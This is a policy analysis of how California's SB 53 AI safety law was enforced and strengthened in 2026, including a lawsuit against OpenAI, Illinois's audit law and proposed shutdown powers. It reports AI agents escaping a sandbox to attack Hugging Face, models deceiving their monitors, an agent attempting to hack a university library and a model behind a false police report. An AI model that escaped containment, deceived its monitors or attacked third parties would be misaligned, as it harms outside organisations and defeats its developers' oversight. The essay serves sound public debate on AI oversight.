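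To accuse OpenAI of failing to report a critical safety incident, Bonta would have had to rely on the deception category and contradict Cal OES, which had said that the incident did not meet the threshold. Yet some of his allegations sound much like that category. In a passage quoted by the Associated Press, he says that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". A judge might wonder why California considers this behavior dangerous enough to sue over when it did not consider it serious enough to require a confidential report.

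An accusation that OpenAI broke its own framework would have been more promising. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework described sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default. If the test environment did not work that way, OpenAI may have broken a binding commitment. But its lawyers could reply that the restriction was in place and the agents found a flaw in it, or that the framework covers models used internally only "in some cases". The state would need internal records to answer these arguments, and Bonta said OpenAI had refused to provide them.

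To prove a fraudulent practice under the Unfair Competition Law, the state has to show that members of the public were likely to be deceived, whether or not OpenAI intended to deceive them. The misleading statement can be about any subject. SB 53's ban on false statements is narrower because it covers fewer subjects and has a good-faith exception.

Public nuisance is the riskier of the two older claims. Bonta has to persuade a court that testing AI models, which happens inside a company, endangers a considerable number of people. He argues, according to IBTimes UK, that unsafe testing has too little social value to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and people who use the internet. OpenAI can reply that the known harm fell on a limited number of organizations and that the rest is speculation. If the state wins on this point, though, it will have a general duty not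 to develop AI models in a way that endangers the public, which SB 53 left out.

### What the use of older law means for SB 53

The case weakens one form of the argument that California would be too timid to enforce SB 53, because it shows that the attorney general is willing to sue a frontier developer that is one of the state's most valuable companies. Bonta sued OpenAI even though, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI investment had helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus, and OpenAI and Anthropic accounted for half of that investment.

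However, the suit is little evidence that SB 53 supplied the means of enforcement, because Bonta could have investigated the same intrusion, served the same kind of subpoena and brought the two claims on the complaint's title page even if Newsom had vetoed SB 53 in 2025. The older laws also give outsiders a role in enforcement that SB 53 does not. On November 12, four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, under the Unfair Competition Law. They want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026).

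The groups' filing, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites incidents involving more than one company. These include a false report to the Philadelphia police, which the groups trace to an Anthropic model, and an OpenAI agent's attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. The groups have thus answered Pusateri's objection that only OpenAI gets sued. But as private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law, they must show that they lost money or property, which the Attorney General doesn't have to do.

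SB 53 makes companies publish documents that Bonta could use against them, but his complaint seems to rely on a voluntary OpenAI policy instead. If Headwaters Wire has summarized the complaint correctly, it holds OpenAI to a promise in the Preparedness Framework, which predates SB 53 and which OpenAI would have published without the law. By July the company had a separate framework for SB 53, the Frontier Governance Framework. No news account of the complaint mentions that framework or any report that SB 53 required OpenAI to publish.

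Some companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, keep a voluntary policy separate from the binding framework. If the court accepts Bonta's approach, that separation will protect them less than their lawyers may have hoped. A company that tells the public it monitors its models continuously, and doesn't, may have misled people whichever document contains the promise. Claim (e), that breaking a safety promise would have consequences, could therefore come true through a law that California has had for decades.

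KPBS reports that much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's own disclosures. OpenAI made many of these voluntarily. In February, Zvi Mowshowitz worried that SB 53 would punish a company for being honest about its failures, and that worry applies at least as strongly here. Lawyers at other companies have presumably noticed that the Attorney General quotes from published incident reports. SB 53 requires so few of these reports that a company can usually choose to say nothing.

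### What a first year of enforcement can show

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that Bonta had sought a penalty under SB 53 from any company, or that any company had paid one. The Midas Project's allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex was ten months old, and his office had announced nothing about it. In the Hugging Face case, 118 days passed between OpenAI's announcement and the lawsuit.

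This difference in speed is suggestive, though the two cases are not very similar. One involved an identified victim, hundreds of agents and worldwide publicity, while the other involved an arguably ambiguous sentence in a policy and no known harm. Any prosecutor would have chosen the first. But SB 53 was supposed to help most with the second kind of case, in which a company departs from its safety plan before any harm occurs. On the public record, California has not yet shown that it will act at that stage.

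A year without penalties has several possible explanations. Companies may have complied, or broken the law without anyone noticing. The Attorney General may be investigating in private, or may have decided the available cases were too weak. He may also have preferred to rely on a law whose meaning courts have already settled. The lawsuit makes the last explanation more plausible, but it doesn't rule out the others.

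California's consumer privacy law shows how judging a law early by its public penalties can mislead. It took effect on January 1, 2020, and the Attorney General could start to enforce it that July. His office announced its first settlement under the law's general provisions in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. The law had led to no public penalties after one year, although the office had been sending businesses private notices of violations since the first day of enforcement.

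The comparison is imperfect, and the differences make SB 53 look worse. The privacy law at first gave businesses 30 days to fix a violation after a warning, which kept many cases out of court. SB 53 has no such period, so the Attorney General could have sought a penalty from the first day. The privacy law also covers a very large number of businesses, any of which might provide a simple first case. SB 53's penalties apply to perhaps half a dozen companies, all of which can afford excellent lawyers. The easiest violations to prove would be a missing framework or a change published without a justification, and xAI's unexplained revision in June may be one. A small penalty for such a violation would be little evidence of whether SB 53 makes AI models safer, but it would show that the state is checking compliance.

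## Attempts to strengthen the law, July to December 2026

Illinois was the first state to go beyond SB 53. On July 6, 2026, two weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It imposes duties much like California's and also requires a yearly outside audit. California passed two laws about AI auditors in September and published a report in November that recommended far stronger rules. None of the report's recommendations had become law by early December.

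### Illinois adds audits

Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and update it every year. *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a later California bill, describes the Illinois text as "largely mirroring" SB 53. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

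The audits begin on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors may see any material they reasonably need for the audit. Their report must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material deviation and assess the company's internal controls. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can read the reports, and the developer must publish a summary.

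California legislators had written a very similar clause into SB 53 and then removed it. The audits it required would have started in 2030, two years later than Illinois's will.

An audit like this would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an auditor with access to OpenAI's records would have had to say whether the company's internal use of the model matched its framework. But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditor checks a company against its own promises. A company with a weak framework can therefore pass easily. In June, two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, had proposed going further. Under their discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, a licensed verifier would check each large developer twice a year and also assess whether its framework was adequate.

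Illinois's SB 315 is the best evidence so far for claim (g), that later laws would reuse parts of SB 53. Both set a $500 million threshold, which suggests copying because SB 53 used $100 million until its last weeks in the Legislature and SB 1047 used the cost of training instead. Both also define catastrophic risk by the same three routes: help with weapons, autonomous attacks and escape from the developer's control. Some of this may have reached Illinois through New York's RAISE Act, which imposes similar duties.

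Davis Wright Tremaine presented three of the whistleblower rules as improvements on California's law, but SB 53 already requires all three: an anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates and quarterly summaries for directors. The firm also mentions access to a state workplace hotline, which seems to be new.

### OpenAI's request to amend SB 53

On August 21, a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its global affairs team posted the details on LinkedIn, and The Next Web reported them. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI defined such incidents narrowly, as conduct that could get past another party's security controls and "compromise the third party's confidential information". It also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules for the whole development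 process, to keep models from getting around a company's internal controls.

OpenAI was only partly right to describe the gap in the law as one of timing. SB 53 already applies to some risks before release, and the Hugging Face case fell outside the loss-of-control category because nobody was hurt. Extending the law to models in training would have changed little if that category had still required an injury.

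OpenAI's definition of an incident would have made more difference, because it requires no injury and would clearly have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It would not have covered an agent that switched off its developer's monitoring, or one that hijacked a website without accessing confidential information.

The monitoring duty also addresses incidents that a company hasn't noticed and so can't report, however short the deadline. OpenAI, for example, says it realized it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it.

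The request came too late for 2026. Politico had doubted there was time to pass the change, and the session ended at the start of September, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here’s what they passed* (2026). Legislators did not change SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models in training without a change in the law.

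### Reverse federalism and OpenAI's motives

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, and it did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. It then backed the New York and Illinois laws. The company calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible versions of the same core protections while Congress debates, and these eventually become the national standard. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI wrote that this "seems kinda like normal federalism to me". The difference, if there is one, is that states are usually free to try different rules, whereas OpenAI wants their rules to be compatible. In 2025 it similarly urged California to harmonize its rules with federal and European ones.

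The plan has partly worked already. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have created "what is essentially a national framework". Lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40% of the US AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026).

Sceptics think OpenAI has something to gain from stricter rules. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed for Fortune, argued that large companies can absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than their competitors. OpenAI said that its tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On the sceptics' view, if OpenAI has to bear that cost anyway, it would like other companies to do the same.

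However, SB 53's penalties don't apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue, and OpenAI's most important rivals include Google and Meta, which can easily pay for monitoring. The cost would matter most to a company just above the revenue threshold.

A more serious worry is that OpenAI wants a mild national standard. Once several states have compatible laws, a company can oppose a stricter bill in any of them by arguing that it would make the laws inconsistent. Congress could then make the common rules federal law and bar states from adding to them. OpenAI's narrow definition of an incident would suit such a plan. However, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the Guardian that he wanted a national law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development, which is much more than SB 53 contains.

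The other common complaint was that the request was good publicity. Pranav Dixit of Business Insider wrote that OpenAI could advertise how good its unreleased models were at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, noted that some of the companies now asking for regulation had been trying to overturn most state AI laws less than a year earlier.

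But legislators can use OpenAI's proposal without trusting the company. Calvin criticized OpenAI's account of its own past but welcomed the specific request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is new to policymakers. A Google DeepMind employee told Dixit that government action was still needed despite OpenAI's pause in training, since only the leading companies are in a position to slow down. A rule that bound every large developer would address that problem even if OpenAI had proposed it for selfish reasons.

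### Whether companies asked for anything new

Claim (h) was that companies would accept more rules or ask for them. A request means most when it would oblige the company to do something new. OpenAI's August request would do so only partly, because the company was already strengthening its monitoring and security after the intrusion.

OpenAI's support for the Illinois law is better evidence. Its framework leaves outside assessment optional, so a compulsory yearly audit would be a new burden. OpenAI also endorsed the bill before Pritzker signed it, when the public knew nothing about the Hugging Face attack, so embarrassment over the attack can't explain the endorsement.

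Anthropic went furthest. In December 2025 it had proposed a federal law that would require published frameworks and protect whistleblowers, but would not require audits or let the government stop a release. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that it was "time to go beyond transparency". He compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test models for the risk of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes his essay at length.

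Anthropic published a more detailed proposal alongside the essay. Under it, independent evaluators would read a company's unredacted risk report, get access to its most capable models and publish their own review. They could openly disagree with the company about the level of risk. SB 53 requires none of this. A power to block releases could cost Anthropic a great deal of money.

So the claim fits Anthropic well and OpenAI fairly well, but much less evidence supports it for the rest of the industry. Several technology trade associations opposed SB 813 even though it would not require any company to be audited.

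### California's laws on AI auditors

On September 9, Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. SB 813 specifies that it does not require any company to hire a verification organization or undergo an audit (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026), so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading.

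SB 813 gives the state a way to decide which outside assessors are credible. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. It must also write procedures for suspending a designation, for example after a misleading audit report. AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors in general and sets standards for their independence and integrity.

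An early version of SB 813 let the Attorney General approve private bodies that would certify AI models, and gave the developer of a certified model a defense in lawsuits over harm. By June 2026 the bill would have created a seven-member state commission to write minimum and advanced safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. The final law has no commission and no separate safety standards. It lets a court consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not decide the case.

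A voluntary law can still be useful by encouraging organizations to become auditors. Legislators had taken audit clauses out of SB 53 and out of bills on companion chatbots and AI in health care. In a letter about AB 1405, the Chamber and its allies had argued that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standards. Legislators were reluctant to require audits without credible auditors, but few organizations had a reason to become auditors until audits were required. SB 813 and AB 1405 start to build a supply of auditors, and the Illinois law creates demand for them from 2028.

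The auditors' independence is a harder problem. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. METR did the work with a model from the same family as those involved in the attack. Its findings were quite damaging to OpenAI, and this arrangement doesn't show that they were biased. But an organization that can't afford to investigate a company without that company's help is in a weak position to demand more access.

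SB 813 would not prevent this. It lets a verification organization accept market-rate payment from the company it assesses, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies will keep working with them.

### Newsom's order of September 18

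Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered the state to carry them out faster and to consider much stronger ones. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the Government Operations Agency must now publish the criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027, and finish key work on the auditor registry by December 1. The deadline for the criteria is eight months earlier than SB 813 required and falls before the first Illinois audits.

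The agency also had to bring in experts and report by November 16 on four possible changes, which Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) lists:

- placing a designated verification organization inside each frontier company's labs to conduct regular audits;
- having such an organization verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that state law already requires;
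- creating a "kill switch", or emergency shutoff, for frontier models and having outsiders keep checking that it works;
- adding losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack to the definition of a critical safety incident.

The order placed none of these duties on companies, but it reopened questions that Newsom had closed in 2024, when he vetoed SB 1047 partly because it might hold back innovation. That bill included outside audits and a shutdown requirement. Its author, Senator Scott Wiener, told CalMatters he was glad that his 2024 framework "is still being used to guide policy in 2026".

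### What the November report proposes

The Government Operations Agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on November 18, two days after Bonta sued OpenAI. The four outside experts who advised on it were Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces the report's main recommendations, and CalMatters gives a fuller list.

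| Proposal | What SB 53 does now | Change to SB 53 or new? | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| State sets baseline standards for safety, security and transparency | Each company chooses its own | New | SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, loosely |
| Licensed organizations test models during training, development and deployment | Companies describe how they use outside assessors | New duty, building on SB 813 | SB 1047's yearly audits |
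| Companies report more kinds of incident, and critical ones within 48 hours | Four kinds, within 15 days | Change | SB 1047's 72-hour reports, with no injury needed |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees | Covers safety and security employees | Change | SB 53's own draft, for contractors |
| Companies show that they can shut models down | Nothing | New | SB 1047 |
| State can order an emergency shutdown | Nothing | New | None in SB 1047, though the Attorney General could have asked a court for an order |
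| State can limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI | Frameworks and confidential summaries cover some internal risks | New | None |
| A surcharge on auditors' fees pays for CalCompute | Orders a plan for CalCompute, if the state funds it | New funding for an existing idea | CalCompute was in SB 1047 |

The baseline standards would change California's approach most, because the state would set the minimum, drawing on national and international standards, instead of leaving it to each company. A company could no longer satisfy the law by writing that it does very little. It is less clear who would have to comply. Newsom's announcement refers to "all AI developers", but UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays the Anadolu news agency's account, limits the standards to major developers of advanced models. The narrower version seems more likely,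 since a small firm could hardly pay for continuous testing.

Licensed verification organizations would turn the standards into tests, run them and give state regulators their unredacted findings. The state could revoke the license of an organization that lost its independence or lacked technical skill. The report also suggests that officials might assign auditors to companies instead of letting each company hire its own. This would help with the pressure Saurous described, because an auditor would no longer need a company's goodwill to get the next job. But if companies still paid the fees, they might argue over how much work an audit needed.

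The 48-hour deadline for critical incidents is stricter than SB 1047's. Employer groups complained in 2025 that a developer might not know all the facts after 15 days, and it will know fewer after two days. An early report is still useful if it is meant to warn the state and the investigation continues afterward. The shorter deadline would achieve little unless Cal OES had enough technical staff to act on such warnings.

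### How a shutdown order would work

The report recommends two shutdown rules. A developer would have to show in advance that it could stop its own models in an emergency. If it then refused to contain a dangerous model, state officials could order it to do so.

According to UA.News, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or of a serious risk that humans would lose control, to issue an order. The order would take effect immediately, before a judge reviewed it. The developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed. Cal OES would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

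The main reason to let officials act before a court does is that a model attacking other computers can do a lot of damage in the time it takes to arrange a hearing. A mistaken order could also be very harmful, because hospitals, banks and public agencies may depend on the same model. The least-restrictive rule is meant to limit that harm. Officials might, for example, cut off a model's internet access in a test environment without touching the version that customers use.

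The state probably wouldn't have used this power against OpenAI in July, because the company stopped the tests itself once it knew what was happening. An order also can't do much about a model whose weights have been stolen or published, since the developer no longer controls every copy.

### Limits on AI that builds AI

The most novel proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. It would let the state cap the development and use of such systems, and it would require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research. SB 53 covers this only indirectly, through its rules on internal use.

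OpenAI has accepted part of the reasoning. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes its view that companies should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement "unless and until it can be done safely". That leaves open who decides when it is safe, so a company could agree with this view and still oppose giving the decision to California.

A cap would also be hard to define. AI models already write much of the code that AI companies use, and no obvious line separates a helpful programming tool from a system that is building its successor. Disclosing computing power could help officials find one, since they would at least see how quickly the automated share of research was growing. In their Carnegie guide, published eight days before the report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues also wanted California to respond to self-improvement and to make sure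 it hears about serious incidents.

### What the proposals take from SB 53

The November report mainly builds on SB 53. If the state follows the September order's plan, verification organizations will check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires. Cal OES would receive incident reports sooner and investigate after shutdowns. The report also keeps SB 53's focus on catastrophic risk and leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health.

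SB 813 takes its redaction rules for verification organizations almost unchanged from SB 53. These organizations can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must explain what they removed and keep the full text for five years.

Many of the stronger duties come from SB 1047, including outside audits, a shutdown capability and reports of dangerous events before anyone is hurt. Newsom's experts seem to have put much of the vetoed bill's content into SB 53's institutions. None of the main proposals revives SB 1047's heavier liability for harm, which was among the parts its opponents disliked most.

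This supports claim (g) within California too, but the support is limited because these are only recommendations. A proposal that reuses SB 53's terms shows that the law was convenient to build on. The evidence would be stronger if the Legislature passed the proposal.

### Whether the incidents or the law produced the change

SB 53 may have made stronger rules easier to write without creating the demand for them. The rival explanation is that rogue AI agents frightened the public in the summer of 2026 and politicians responded. CalMatters attributed the September order to growing public alarm, and Newsom cited dozens of recent incidents in his November announcement. The proposals also fit this explanation. Wider incident reporting would address a gap that the Hugging Face case exposed, and the shutdown power would address the fear that a company might fail to contain its own agents.

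Most of the efforts to introduce audits clearly came before OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, so they could not have been a response to it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* shows that Bauer-Kahan had proposed a registry of AI auditors in 2025. Amodei's essay and the federal discussion draft both appeared in June 2026, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) ordered a study of verification organizations, probably also before the disclosure, since the legislature holds its regular session at the start of the year.

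The incidents did not immediately lead to mandatory audits, either. California's legislators, who had repeatedly declined to require audits, had only about six weeks between OpenAI's disclosure and the end of the session. Despite the alarm in August, they passed SB 813 without a duty to use its auditors and without the commission it had contained in June.

SB 53's supporters had hoped that legislators would learn from company reports what to regulate. There is no sign that this happened here. The incidents Newsom cited became known mainly through voluntary disclosures, outside investigators and the press. He did not credit an SB 53 filing with revealing them, either in his order or in his announcement.

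The law had an influence that its supporters had not planned. Because SB 53 defined a critical safety incident, Cal OES had to say whether the Hugging Face attack qualified, and it said the attack did not. Critics could then object to a specific sentence in the statute, and OpenAI, Newsom and his experts all proposed changing what the definition covers. Without SB 53, they would first have had to argue for creating a reporting system.

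On balance, the incidents best explain why California acted in September and why it considered emergency powers. The push for audits had started earlier and had support from two leading companies. SB 53 mostly explains the form of the proposals. If it had never passed, legislators might well have revived SB 1047 after the attack.

### From recommendations to bills

Newsom risked little by recommending strong rules, because he leaves office in January and will not have to negotiate or enforce most of them. He is also widely expected to run for president, and he promoted the proposals in Washington as a blueprint for state legislation. In September he had raised the possibility of a special session of the Legislature. When the report appeared, CalMatters expected legislators to take up new bills when they returned to Sacramento on December 7.

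His successor, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, welcomed the report's progress on independent evaluation. His published comments did not endorse shutdown orders or limits on self-improvement, which would restrict Anthropic more than independent evaluation would.

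Voters elected Wiener to Congress in November, so he will not be in Sacramento to write the bill. He has pledged to introduce AI safety legislation in Congress. In February, according to Broadband Breakfast, he predicted that audits could return under California's next governor. The state's own report now recommends audits, but in the remarks CalMatters quotes, Becerra made commitments only on incident reporting and shutdowns.
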